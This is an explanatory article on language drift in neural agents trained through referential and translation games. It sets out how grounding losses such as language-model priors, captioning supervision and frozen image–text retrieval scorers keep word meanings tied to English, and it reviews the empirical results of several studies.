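# Visual and multimodal grounding losses as anchors on word meaning in communicating agents

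## How trained agents change the meaning of words

Language drift is an artificial agent's gradual departure from the human language it started with. It appears when training rewards a result, such as a correct guess or a finished task, but doesn't constrain the wording. Much of the research uses pairs of small neural networks that first learn English from text and then practise a cooperative game with each other. As the pair gets better at the game, its English becomes garbled, or stays fluent but no longer means what it used to. One remedy is a grounding loss, an extra term in the training objective that ties each message to a picture or some other observation, so that a message which misdescribes the picture lowers the score.

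The usual test bed is the referential game, a descendant of the signalling games the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built a simple version. A program selects two pictures, a target and a distractor. One network, the speaker, receives both pictures with the target marked and sends a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. A second network, the listener, receives the symbol and the unmarked pictures, and picks a picture. Both networks get a task reward of 1 if the pick is right and 0 otherwise. Later versions use whole sentences and more distractors. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, allowed messages of up to 14 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 and used 127 distractors.

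Training the listener is easy, because after each round the program knows which picture was right and can correct it directly. The speaker is harder. Words are discrete, so there is no way to shift a word slightly and see whether the score improves, and with about 10⁵⁶ possible messages nobody can try them all. The common solution is a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. It treats the speaker as a probability distribution q(m|t) over messages m given the target t, samples one message, plays the round, and moves the speaker's parameters in the direction

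(R − b) ∇ log q(m|t)

where R is the reward and b is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. If the pair has been winning 60% of its rounds, a win makes the words just used more likely, with weight 0.4, and a loss makes them less likely, with weight 0.6. Every word in the message gets the same push whether it helped or not. No part of the formula refers to what the words mean in English. Havrylov and Titov trained faster with a different method, which passes approximate gradients through the message itself, but it optimises the same kind of score and so leaves the same freedom.

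### Why the game does not hold words in place

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies the problem in a game small enough to solve on paper. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The listener then presses a button, which should be red for a triangle and blue for a square. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, not on the message, so the agents can win every round either by using the messages with their English meanings or by swapping them. With ten words for ten objects, there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and only one of them is English.

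Which code the pair ends up with depends on where it starts. Give each agent a single number: θ_S is the probability that the speaker sends the English message for the shape, and θ_L the probability that the listener presses the button the message names. The chance of winning is

J = θ_S θ_L + (1 − θ_S)(1 − θ_L)

Gradient ascent on J raises θ_L when θ_S is above one half and lowers it when θ_S is below. θ_L affects θ_S in the same way. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends in the swapped code whenever θ_S + θ_L starts below 1. For example, a listener that understands English fairly well (0.7) and a poor speaker (0.2) win 38% of rounds at first. By the end they win every round, but the listener has unlearned its English.

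The same result implies that if both agents start above one half, the game alone keeps them in English. A pretrained pair should start well above one half on common words, yet pretrained agents do drift. In the translation game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), for example, "punk" came to stand for "child". The simple model therefore does not fully explain why pretrained agents drift. Drift probably starts with words that one of the agents barely knows, where the starting point is close to one half and a few lucky rounds can decide the outcome. Networks with thousands of words can also change in many more ways than a single number can describe, and Jacob and colleagues limit their proof to the simplest agents.

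The training of large language models has the same gap. Developers now train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. When the reward depends only on the final answer, it places no constraint on the chain of thought, the text the model writes before answering. The chain of thought plays the same role as the message in the button game. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this kind of training does not set an upper limit on how far a model can move from human language, whereas training it to imitate a fixed set of written solutions does.

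To test what happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, then had other models guess each answer from part of the working, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve almost none of the problems before training, the working was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For Qwen, which could already solve many of them, there was practically no difference. Separate reinforcement-learning runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's working than separate imitation runs were, which fits the idea that many codes work equally well. The evidence is somewhat limited because the study used one data set and small models. It is also hard to tell a new meaning from an ordinary mistake in one of their examples of drift, a Llama trace that conflates the price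 of a dog with the price of grooming it, because the Llama models reached only 23% accuracy after reinforcement learning.

Drift also takes different forms, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes structural, semantic and pragmatic drift.

- Structural drift is loss of grammar and fluency. The speaker sends "dog dog sand the the".
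- Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, so that messages are no longer literally true. The speaker sends "a cat is running on a beach", and the listener, having learned the new meaning, picks the dog.
- Pragmatic drift leaves messages fluent and true, but the trained listener reads more or other things into them than a human would. Both pictures show a dog on a beach, one at noon and one at dusk. The speaker sends "a dog is on a beach" and the listener picks dusk every time, because the pair has come to use that sentence for darker pictures. A person would have to guess.

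### What a language model adds

The cheapest defence is a model of ordinary English text. Lee and colleagues add its verdict to the speaker's reward:

R = R_task + β log p_LM(m)

Here p_LM(m) is the probability that the language model assigns to the message as a piece of English, and β sets how much this counts. "Dog dog sand the the" gets a tiny probability, so this term works against structural drift. Havrylov and Titov use a close relative, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

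KL(q(m|t) ‖ p_LM(m)) = Σ_m q(m|t) log [ q(m|t) / p_LM(m) ]

The penalty equals the negative average of log p_LM(m) minus the entropy of the speaker's messages. Subtracting it from the reward therefore adds the same bonus for likely English, plus a bonus for varied wording.

In both formulas the language model is given only the message, not the picture. Suppose the speaker swaps "red" and "blue" everywhere, and the language model assigns each sentence the same probability as its swapped version. The bonus log p_LM(m) is then the same for both versions, and the KL sum has the same terms in a different order, so its total doesn't change. The speaker can therefore call every red thing blue without penalty. Havrylov and Titov noted this in 2017, calling their penalty "a weak form of grounding" and warning that "red" may come to refer to blue.

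Real words are seldom exactly equally likely, but this is of limited help, because the language model can only pull the frequencies of words in the game towards their frequencies in text. Suppose it gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4, and 60% of the targets are red. English then has an average log-probability of −0.673 per message and the swapped code −0.754, a mild penalty of 0.081. If only 40% of the targets are red, the two averages are reversed and the swapped code scores higher.

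A conditional prior scores the message given the input, p(m|t). For pictures this is a pretrained captioner; in a translation game it is a pretrained translator that receives the source sentence. "A blue ball" is perfectly good English and a poor caption for a red ball, so a conditional prior can penalise the swap. Bayes' rule shows how it relates to the plain language model:

log p(m|t) = log p(m) + log p(t|m) − log p(t)

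The term log p(m) is the language-model reward again, and log p(t) is constant for any given picture. The remaining term, log p(t|m), is the log-probability of recovering the picture from the message. So a conditional prior amounts to a language model plus a test of whether the message identifies its picture. The identity is exact only when all the terms come from one consistent model, so it will not hold exactly for separately trained networks. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) use log p(m) to measure structural drift and log p(m|t) to measure semantic drift.

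A conditional prior also has a drawback, since it pulls the speaker towards what the captioner would say. If the captioner writes "a ball" for most pictures of balls, naming the colour lowers the message's score under the prior, even in a game where only colour matters.

### Losses that use the picture

The most direct grounding loss is supervised naming or captioning. People have labelled or described some pictures, and the speaker must reproduce their words while it also learns the game. With a human caption c₁, c₂, … the combined loss that Havrylov and Titov minimise is

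L = −Σ_k log q(c_k | c₁ … c_{k−1}, t) + λ L_game

where L_game is low when the listener finds the target and λ weights it. In the 2016 paper Lazaridou and colleagues use object labels instead of captions and switch at random between the two tasks, half the time naming and half the time playing. The speaker trains on both tasks and the listener on the game. Neither network is frozen. The fixed point is the set of human labels, much as a fixed set of written solutions is what bounds drift in Sullivan and Koller's theorem for imitation. The protection reaches the game only because the two tasks share parameters. A speaker with enough capacity to keep them apart could, in principle, caption in English and play in code.

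A retrieval reward needs no human caption for the pictures in the game. It uses a scorer, a model that returns a similarity s(m, x) between a message m and any picture x, and it pays the speaker when the target comes out ahead. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

R_ret = log [ exp s(m, t) / Σ_x exp s(m, x) ]

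The sum runs over the target and all the distractors, of which there are 99 during training. The scorer is CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP stays frozen, and REINFORCE updates only the captioner's language components, with R_ret as the reward.

An older form of retrieval loss works with a margin:

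ℓ = Σ_x max(0, α − s(m, t) + s(m, x))

where x now runs over the distractors alone. Each distractor adds to the loss unless the target beats it by at least α. Once the target leads by that much everywhere, the loss is zero and stops pushing, whereas the softmax version still pays a little more for a wider lead. Faghri, Fleet and colleagues (2017), in *VSE++*, train an image–text scorer with a loss of this type. They add a mirror-image term over wrong captions, and in their preferred version they replace each sum by its largest entry, so that only the most confusable picture and the most confusable caption count. Lee and colleagues pretrain such a scorer and put its judgement of the English message into the speaker's reward, while the objective that trains their two agents leaves the scorer alone.

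Havrylov and Titov's game loss is this same margin formula with α = 1, except that the similarity comes from the listener, which is learning alongside the speaker. This loss does not anchor word meanings, because if the speaker swaps two words, the listener adjusts and the loss returns to its previous value. Whether a retrieval formula keeps words tied to their English meanings depends on where the scorer learned its words and whether it can change afterwards.

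Reconstruction is the remaining family. A decoder receives the message and tries to rebuild what the speaker observed. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, minimise the squared error

‖φ(o) − φ̂(m)‖²

where φ(o) is a vector of features that the agent's image encoder computes from the observation o, and φ̂(m) is the decoder's attempt at that vector from the message alone. Message encoder, decoder and game-playing policy all train together, with no frozen scorer. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the purpose of such losses as making messages carry information about the environment, and that is a weaker demand than making them carry English. A decoder that learns from a swapped code rebuilds the observation just as well. Lin and colleagues say themselves that their agents need not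 use the same symbols to mean the same things. This does no harm in their experiments, where the agents have no English to lose. To protect English, the decoder would have to learn from English descriptions first and then stay frozen.

### Red and blue balls

In a small example that compares the terms, the target is a red ball or a blue ball, equally often, and the other ball is the distractor. The speaker sends one word. The language model gives "red" and "blue" a probability of 0.5 each. A frozen scorer gives 0.9 to the picture that matches the word and 0.1 to the other. Partway through training, the speaker swaps the two words, and the jointly trained listener adapts.

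| Training signal | Words as in English | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Task success with a jointly trained listener | 100% | 100% |
| Language-model prior | log 0.5 = −0.693 | log 0.5 = −0.693 |
| Frozen scorer | log 0.9 = −0.105 | log 0.1 = −2.303 |
| Colour-blind frozen scorer | log 0.5 = −0.693 | log 0.5 = −0.693 |

Only the ordinary frozen scorer separates the two codes, by 2.197 per message. A captioner that gives the right word a probability of 0.9 would produce the same two figures as a conditional prior, because both words and both pictures are equally common here and the other terms in Bayes' rule cancel. A softmax probability of 0.9 corresponds to a similarity lead of 2.197, so with α = 1 the margin loss is also lower for English, at 0 compared with 3.197 after the swap. If the scorer kept learning from the agents' own messages, it would soon give 0.9 to the swapped pairs and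 the difference would disappear.

Even with a penalty of 2.197, agents that have drifted from English may not return to it. Suppose both agents have already swapped the words, and the speaker alone goes back to English. It gains 2.197β from the scorer, but the listener picks the wrong ball every time, so the task reward falls from 1 to 0. The speaker comes out ahead only if β is above about 0.46. Any positive β makes English the better code for the pair, but a small β can leave them stuck in the worse one. The anchor is therefore more effective if it acts from the first step of training, before a private code has formed.

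The pair loses nothing by using English in this game, because both codes win every round. But Sullivan and Koller prove that for language models, any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. Their proof relies on the highest reward requiring all probability to be on a single answer, which by their measure is infinitely far from human language. They leave open how much a modest cap would lower the reward.

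The colour-blind scorer cannot distinguish the balls, so it returns 0.5 for each whatever the word, and the swap again goes unpenalised even though the scorer is frozen and uses pictures. In general, an anchor penalises only changes it can detect. A language model detects broken grammar and odd word frequencies. A frozen image–text scorer detects a change of meaning if its features register the difference and the distractors make it relevant to identifying the target. With a red ball as target and a green cube as distractor, a message about shape would be enough to identify the target, and the scorer might barely penalise a wrong colour word.

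The pair of agents that uses "a dog is on a beach" for the darker photograph tests the rule in another way. A captioner used as a conditional prior does not penalize this use, because the sentence is a likely caption for the target. The sentence is equally true of both photographs, so a frozen retrieval scorer that compares the target with the actual distractor returns about log 0.5, which gives the speaker some incentive to mention the light. If the scorer draws its distractors from unrelated pictures, that incentive disappears.

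Comparing agents on shared observations can also serve as a check after training. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events, certifying the terms on which they rarely disagree, and restricting their reasoning to those terms. Disagreement fell by 72 to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. But the test only compares the agents with one another, so two agents that had both swapped "red" and "blue" would agree and pass. Detecting the swap would require a third party that learned the words elsewhere.

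## Teaching the speaker object names and captions during the game

Human names and captions are the most obvious outside source of word meanings, and two 2017 conference papers were the first to use them in a referential game. Lazaridou and colleagues taught the speaker the names of objects, and Havrylov and Titov taught it to write captions. Both teams also ran the game without any human language, which provides a baseline.

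### Object names between rounds of the game

Lazaridou and colleagues used pictures of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Agents trained only on the game won 99 to 100% of test rounds, but their symbols were nothing like object names. One speaker design used only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things. Another, better suited to comparing the two pictures, used up to 58 of the 100 available symbols.

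To see whether these symbols had sensible meanings, the team measured their purity. They grouped objects by the symbol the speaker used most often for each one, then calculated the share of each group that belonged to its most common broad category, such as mammals or weapons. If one symbol covers cows, horses, sheep and guns, its purity is 75%. The best speaker trained on the game alone reached 46%.

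The team then added names, an idea borrowed from AlphaGo, the Go program that combined human games with games against itself. The speaker split its time between the game and naming single ImageNet pictures, choosing from 100 of the object names. The same layers processed the pictures in both tasks. Sharing only those layers would not tie symbol 17 to name 17, so the two tasks presumably shared some output weights too, though the paper doesn't say so. The agents still reached full success in the game, and the speaker now used 88 symbols, with purity rising to 70%.

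Some of that rise comes from the larger number of symbols. When a speaker spreads its objects over more symbols, each group is smaller and more likely to contain similar objects by chance. Lazaridou and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with that of a random assignment. The 70% is 37 points above chance, compared with 27 for the best game-only speaker and 23 for the one with the same picture features and vocabulary size. After this correction, the gain from teaching names is 10 to 14 points, rather than the 24 or more in the raw scores.

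Purity also doesn't measure whether the symbols keep their English meanings. If the speaker always used "cow" for guns and "gun" for cows, the groups of objects and the purity score would stay the same. A better test is whether the speaker uses the taught name for a taught object. The target had one of the 100 names in 632 test pairs, and the speaker sent that name in 47% of them, compared with 1% by chance.

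The 47% match is strong evidence that the speaker used what it learned from the naming task in the game, but it is fairly low given that the speaker was practising those names half the time. In the other 53% of cases the speaker sent a different word, which the listener evidently still understood, since the pair was winning essentially every round. Some of these words may be recognition errors, such as calling a lime a lemon, and others may be private usage that developed during the game. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the naming task alone, so we can't tell how much of the 53% comes from each.

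Another reason to expect stretched meanings is that the speaker had only 100 symbols for the game's 463 kinds of object. Even a speaker that remembered every name it was taught had to use "cat" or "apple" for several other things. This raises the question of whether people can understand words used this broadly.

### Dolphin for the sea

Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with a second set of pictures. The speaker kept learning its 100 ImageNet names, but now played the game on regions cut out of ordinary photographs from ReferItGame, a data set in which people wrote phrases to pick out parts of a scene. The agents again reached perfect success, this time using all 100 symbols.

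The team sampled about three successful rounds for each symbol, 298 in total, and replaced the symbol with its English name. For each round, ten people then chose which of the two pictures went better with the word. The human phrases for the pictures contained at least one of the 100 taught words in only 25 of the 298 pairs, so in most rounds the speaker had no correct name to use. People still picked the right picture 68% of the time.

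Guessing between two pictures gives 50% accuracy. If people guessed whenever they didn't understand the word, their 68% accuracy means they understood it in 36% of cases. The statistical test leaves little doubt that they did better than chance, but the trained listener got every one of these rounds right. People therefore missed most of the information that the listener got from the speaker's words.

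For a picture of open sea, the speaker sent "dolphin", and all ten people chose the sea. For a picture of land, it sent "fence", and eight out of ten chose the land. Lazaridou and colleagues compare this to metonymy, which is naming a thing by something associated with it. By a strict standard, using "dolphin" this way is semantic drift, because the picture contains no dolphin. But people share the association, so they can understand the message without having interacted with the speaker before.

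"Dolphin" works as a clue for a picture of the sea partly because the choice is so easy. It's a good clue when the other picture shows a patch of grass, but it would be a poor one if that picture showed a boat or a beach. It's also unclear how much the game contributed. Photographs of dolphins usually contain a lot of water, so a network that had only learned the 100 names might well answer "dolphin" to a picture of the sea. The human test didn't include a speaker trained on names alone, which would have been a useful comparison.

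### A penalty for unlikely English

Havrylov and Titov made the game harder by showing the speaker only the target and using 127 distractors, so a random guess would succeed less than 1% of the time. The pictures came from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human captions.

Without any human language, the agents found the target 95.65% of the time. Their code had some structure, but not that of English. In a version with messages of up to five words, messages starting with word 5747 went with pictures of animals, and those starting with 5747, 5747, 7125 went with a particular type of bear. Word 5747 in third position had no obvious connection with animals.

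Havrylov and Titov then added their KL penalty, which pulls messages towards the statistics of a language model. They trained the language model on the captions of half the training pictures and trained the agents on the other half, without captions. For comparison, they also trained a listener on pairs of pictures and human captions, to see how well natural language works in this game.

| Messages | Success | Omission score | Updates to train |
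|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own code, no penalty | 95.65% | 0.193 | 27,600 |
| Agents' code with the KL penalty | 52.51% | 0.258 | 11,600 |
| Human captions | 52.51% | 0.287 | 16,100 |

The omission score measures how much a message depends on its most important word. Suppose the listener gives the target a probability of 0.8 after "a dog on a beach", and 0.3 if "dog" is missing. The drop is 0.5, and if no other word causes a larger drop, that is the score for the sentence. In English sentences, a few content words carry most of the information, so they should score higher than a code that spreads its information evenly, as the letters of a word do. The penalty moved the agents' score most of the way from that of their own code to the score for human language.

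The agents with the penalty may not have learned something close to English, even though they also match human captions exactly on success. Both measures would be the same if the agents had swapped "red" and "blue", which the penalty allows. An anonymous conference reviewer of Havrylov and Titov's paper wrote that it was hard to conclude much from the result and suggested varying the strength of the penalty to show how success trades off against naturalness, but the published table includes only one strength.

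The fall from 95.65% to 52.51% is just as hard to interpret, because the penalty discourages informative messages of every kind. Averaged over all pictures, it splits into two parts:

average KL penalty = I(m; t) + KL(q(m) ‖ p_LM(m))

Here q(m) is the overall frequency of each message across all pictures, and I(m; t) is the mutual information, or how much a message reveals about its target. Only the second term concerns resemblance to English. The first penalizes the speaker for conveying any information about the target. To win every round against 127 distractors, a message must carry at least log 128, or about 4.85 nats of information, and the first term penalizes all of it even if the speaker's English is flawless. This penalty therefore probably causes some of the drop in success, and that part of the drop is weak evidence of how well English suits the game.

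### Captions for a quarter of the pictures

To keep the speaker from using "red" to mean "blue", Havrylov and Titov proposed also training it on captions. They provided human captions for 25% of the training pictures, used the other 75% for the game, and added the two losses together. They trained a second speaker on the same captions without the game.

The speaker that played the game and the one that didn't wrote almost equally good captions. They scored 0.590 and 0.594, respectively, on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Both scored 19.5 out of 100 on BLEU for four-word sequences. The only visible difference was length, with the speaker that played the game averaging 13.93 words per caption and the other averaging 12.85.

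Havrylov and Titov had hoped that the game would improve the captions, and another reviewer called the experiment a negative result. It is more encouraging about drift, since playing the game could easily have ruined the captions and did not. The design also helps, because the speaker received a single picture and a start symbol in both the game and the captioning task, with nothing to indicate which it was doing. Its captions for new pictures are therefore also the messages it would send in the game, at least when it picks the most likely word at each step. Lazaridou's speaker received two pictures in the game and one in the naming task, so it could in principle have used words differently in each.

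The evidence has two gaps, though. First, the paper gives no success rate for this pair of agents. If the weight on the game was small, the speaker may have been little more than a captioner, with nothing to make it drift. The extra word per caption suggests that the game had some influence, but it doesn't show that the agents played well. Second, nobody checked what individual words referred to. A score averaged over thousands of captions barely changes if the speaker misuses a few uncommon words, and drift is most likely to begin with such words. Havrylov and Titov argue well that captions should hold meanings in place, and their results are compatible with this, but they did not test it. They also had no human listeners, unlike Lazaridou and colleagues.

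### Words and pictures without labels

People can't label everything, so it matters what happens outside the labelled set. In Lazaridou's ReferItGame experiment, every symbol had an English name, but most of the pictures contained none of the named things. The speaker extended the words it knew to those pictures. It is worse when some words have no labelled examples.

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, studied that case in a game with ten words for ten types of object. They taught the agents the correct meaning of four words and then let them play. During play, the agents tended to give each remaining word a separate meaning. When the agents played first and were taught afterwards, the teaching corrected the taught words but left different words with the same meaning, and the agents could no longer solve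 the task.

The untaught words can each have a separate meaning and still have the wrong one. With four words fixed, the agents can match the other six words to the other six types of object in 720 ways. All 720 win every round, but only one agrees with the intended language. The lessons reduce the number of possible codes from 3,628,800 to 720 only by fixing the taught words and preventing the others from taking those meanings. Real pictures help a little more because a network is likely to treat similar-looking things alike, which is probably why the word "dolphin" came to be used for the sea.

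Training large language models on human-written solutions has the same weakness. Sullivan and Koller suggest that the language drift seen in current reasoning models arose during reinforcement learning on novel reasoning tasks, where the model has to go beyond what it learned by imitation.

Supervision has to continue during the game, even for the labelled words. Lowe and colleagues also ran a game with real pictures and English captions, alternating between blocks of captioning and blocks of play. Most blocks of play temporarily made the agents worse at English, but the next block of captioning more than made up for the loss. Agents that did all their captioning first and then only played did much worse than agents that alternated.

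Regular correction can fail too. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) added a supervised loss to a translation game without pictures. The agents' English held up for about 150,000 steps, then suddenly collapsed. Giving the supervised loss more weight only delayed the collapse. It came just as the supervised and game losses began to push the speaker in opposite directions, possibly because the human examples came from general text and the game data came from picture captions. Lazaridou's ReferItGame speaker had a similar mismatch between its supervised data and its game, but the paper doesn't track its use of the taught names during training, so we can't tell how stable that use was.

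### How many labels the game can replace

Captions are expensive, and MSCOCO covers only around 100 types of object, as Dutta and Dukkipati (2025) point out in *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*. Both 2017 papers aimed to get more out of a few labels by letting the agents also practise on unlabelled pictures.

Later work partly supports this. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou, 2021) used 5,000 captioned pictures and a game with nine distractors. Training on captions alone gave a BLEU score of 24.2, and mixing captions with the game gave 26.1. The best result, 29.3, came from training each new speaker with a listener that had already practised with many earlier speakers, which makes it harder for one pair to develop private habits. The agents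 had a vocabulary of only 100 words, so the scores don't measure how well they use rarer words. On pictures from a different collection, the pair found the target 70.2% of the time, compared with 78.9% for agents trained on that collection.

Dutta and Dukkipati got a smaller gain from a much harder game, with 1,249 distractors. Their supervised captioner's BLEU score rose from 32.8 to 34.3 after about 12 hours of play, during which it received no captions. Havrylov and Titov had looked for this improvement and not found it. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to be sure why, but the number of distractors is a likely reason. Dutta and Dukkipati also briefly trained a different speaker on captions before the game, then varied the number of distractors. With 1,249 distractors it reached 31.2, but with 14 it reached only 3.4, because it had learned to mention little besides colours, which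 were often enough to win. Judging by this result, a game with one distractor, like Lazaridou's, puts hardly any pressure on the speaker to describe the picture properly, so the speaker must learn to do so almost entirely from the labels.

The choice of listener mattered even more. When Dutta and Dukkipati replaced the listener's usual language model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, with one of 355 million, the BLEU score fell to 0.6 and the messages became gibberish. Yet the target was still among the listener's top ten choices in 80% of the games. So a large number of distractors does not keep the speaker's messages in English if the listener can use messages that aren't.

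Another option is to train the agents without labels and translate their private code afterwards. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) did this without matched pairs of messages and English sentences, and found that codes were easier to translate when the game involved a wider variety of content. This could help people read an existing code, but it looks less promising as a way of teaching agents English, because the agents then have to unlearn what they invented. Lowe and colleagues tested this under very favourable conditions, using invented languages that had the same structure as the target language and differed only in word order and in which word went with which meaning. A student trained on those languages still needed three times as many labelled examples as one whose teachers had started with the labels.

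## Rewarding English messages that retrieve the right picture in a translation game

Labels and captions show a speaker the words that people chose for a picture. In 2019, Lee and colleagues tried a looser anchor, letting the speaker word its messages freely while a frozen scorer checked whether each message still picked out the right picture. They used a translation game, where every message has a human-written counterpart, so they could measure how far the speaker's English had moved from the human wording. They also varied the language model and the pictures separately, so we can ask how much each contributed.

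### From French to German by way of English

The speaker receives a French sentence and writes an English message. The listener receives only the message and writes a German sentence. The pair succeeds if the German is close to a human translation of the French. As in the button game, nothing in that goal requires the message to be English.

Both agents are small translation networks. Lee and colleagues first trained them separately on IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks. The speaker learned to translate French to English, and the listener English to German. They then trained the two together on Multi30k, a set of captioned photographs. Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016), in *Multi30K*, built this set from Flickr30k, which has 31,014 photographs with five English captions each. They paid professional translators to translate one caption per photograph into German. Elliott, Barrault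 and colleagues (2017), in *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation*, later added French. The training set has 29,000 photographs, each with a matching caption in all three languages.

The game uses only the French and German captions for training and reserves the English captions for the final evaluation. Only the scorer receives the photographs, so the two trained agents can translate sentences that have no picture.

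Drift is measured as a fall in the speaker's BLEU score, which was 27.18 before the game. BLEU counts how many of a message's words, and sequences of up to four words, also occur in the human English caption, and it deducts points from messages that are too short. Drift would be harder to measure this way if the speaker were describing a picture, because it might truthfully mention the dog, the beach or the weather. In the translation game, the French sentence determines what the message should contain.

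BLEU is a crude measure of meaning, though. Replacing "child" with "kid" lowers the score as much as replacing it with "punk". Lee and colleagues give "a pair of elephants and a large feline" as an acceptable way to convey two elephants and one lion, but that message would score close to zero against the original wording. The speaker learned its English from talks, so merely picking up the style of captions would raise its score above the starting value, even if some of its words had changed meaning.

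The German translations also contain errors. The translators didn't see the photographs, and one turned a girl "gliding" down the street on skates into a girl who floats. In such cases the translation reward favours English that leads the listener to repeat the mistake, while the retrieval reward favours a message about skating.

### Three terms in the speaker's reward

The listener trains in the usual supervised way. After each message, the program raises the probability that the listener gives to the human German sentence. The speaker trains by REINFORCE, and with every term switched on its reward is

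R = log p_L(g|m) + β_LM log p_LM(m) + β_G log p_G(x|m)

Here m is the English message, g the human German sentence and x the photograph. The first term is the task reward, which is the listener's log-probability of the correct German sentence. The second is the language-model prior, and the third is the retrieval reward from the frozen scorer. The weights β_LM and β_G scale the last two terms. The speaker receives the reward once, when the message is complete. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the language-model reward after each word, but this worked less well, possibly because the speaker then focused on fluency and neglected the task.

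If the speaker starts to write "punk" for "child", only the third term should fall and stay low. The scorer learned "punk" from captions people wrote, so it should rate pictures of punks above the picture of the child.

The scorer is VSE++, trained on Flickr30k. It turns the picture and the message into vectors and compares them. Lee and colleagues write its contribution as a log-probability but also call it a ranking loss. Unfortunately, they don't report which other pictures the right one is compared with, and those pictures determine which words matter.

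The scorer was also unreliable. Faghri and colleagues tested a version with the same kind of fixed picture features but a text network twice as wide. Given a human caption and 1,000 Flickr30k photographs, it ranked the right photograph first 32.3% of the time and in the top ten 72.1% of the time. CLIP is a much stronger scorer.

A cap on message length affects all the results. The reward gives the speaker no reason to stop, and early versions kept sending the same word, so Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French sentence. They did this to make the measurement fair, since padding lowers BLEU whatever the rest of the message is like, but the cap also prevents some of the drift itself. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, rebuilt the game and trained it with and without the cap. English BLEU fell by 6.0 points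 with the cap and 10.2 without it, so even the "unconstrained" speaker in the original experiment was partly protected from drift.

### How much English survived

Lee and colleagues trained each version three times. The table gives average BLEU scores, with standard deviations in brackets. Before the game, the pair scored 27.18 for English and 16.30 for German.

| Language model in the reward | English, no pictures | English, with retrieval | German, no pictures | German, with retrieval |
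|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 (0.67) | 14.20 (1.58) | 24.51 (1.48) | 26.23 (1.08) |
| WikiText103 (Wikipedia articles) | 21.63 (1.25) | 23.65 (1.91) | 26.88 (0.12) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 (1.40) | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.66 (0.34) | 27.86 (0.24) |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 (1.14) | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.60 (0.27) | 27.82 (0.41) |
| All three | 23.60 (1.05) | 24.75 (0.40) | 27.67 (0.39) | 28.08 (0.73) |

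With the task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by 8 points. Most of this drift in English did little for the task, so it is doubtful that the agents gave up English because a private code worked better. When Lee and colleagues froze the speaker and trained only the listener, German still rose to 22.37. Training the speaker as well added about 2 points of German and lowered English by almost 15.

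The retrieval reward on its own barely helped, raising the English score from 12.38 to 14.20. A small gain is to be expected, because a scorer can often find the right photograph from "dog dog sand" and nothing in its training penalises bad grammar. Language models helped far more. Even the one trained on Wikipedia raised the English score by 9 points, and adding the retrieval reward to each language model raised it by a further 1.1 to 2.0 points.

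The language model had already recovered most of the 14.8 points that the task reward removed, and the pictures recovered between a third and just over half of the rest. The best version, with MS COCO captions and pictures, ended within a point of the starting score.

German improved as well. The constrained pairs all beat the unconstrained one, and their best average, 28.08, is not far below the 30.73 of a single network that Lee and colleagues trained directly from French to German. This is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's proof that a cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach, because REINFORCE is a noisy search that usually stops well short of that best reward. Keeping the speaker close to English means it tries messages that the listener can already partly translate.

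The learning curves show that the speaker with only a language model gained some of its fluency by losing content. Its messages were slightly more probable as English than those from the speaker with both terms, but they were further from what the human captions said.

### Whether the gain could be luck

Three runs per version is a small sample when the standard deviations are about as large as the gains. Lee and colleagues tested for significance by taking the run with the median German score from each version and comparing the two sets of English sentences, reference by reference. The versions with and without pictures differed at p < 0.02 with every language model.

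That test shows that one trained speaker writes different English from another, but not that the difference would recur if someone trained both again. With a standard deviation of 1.91, two runs of the Wikipedia version with pictures would typically differ by about 2.2 points, more than the 2.0 points that pictures added. With enough sentences, even those two runs could differ significantly on this test.

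If we use the variation between runs instead, none of the English gains is convincing by itself. But all five go in the same direction, and averaged over the four language models the gain is about 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. That standard error treats the runs as independent, but they all used the same kind of scorer and probably the same pretrained agents, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Pictures probably help by a point or so. There isn't enough evidence to say they help more with one language model than another.

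Lee and colleagues also chose the reward weights and the stopping point by the German score on separate development data. This is reasonable, but it means the English scores come from the point in training when German was at its best. They don't show whether English would have held steady with further training, which is important for a method meant to counter drift.

### Which words the pictures kept

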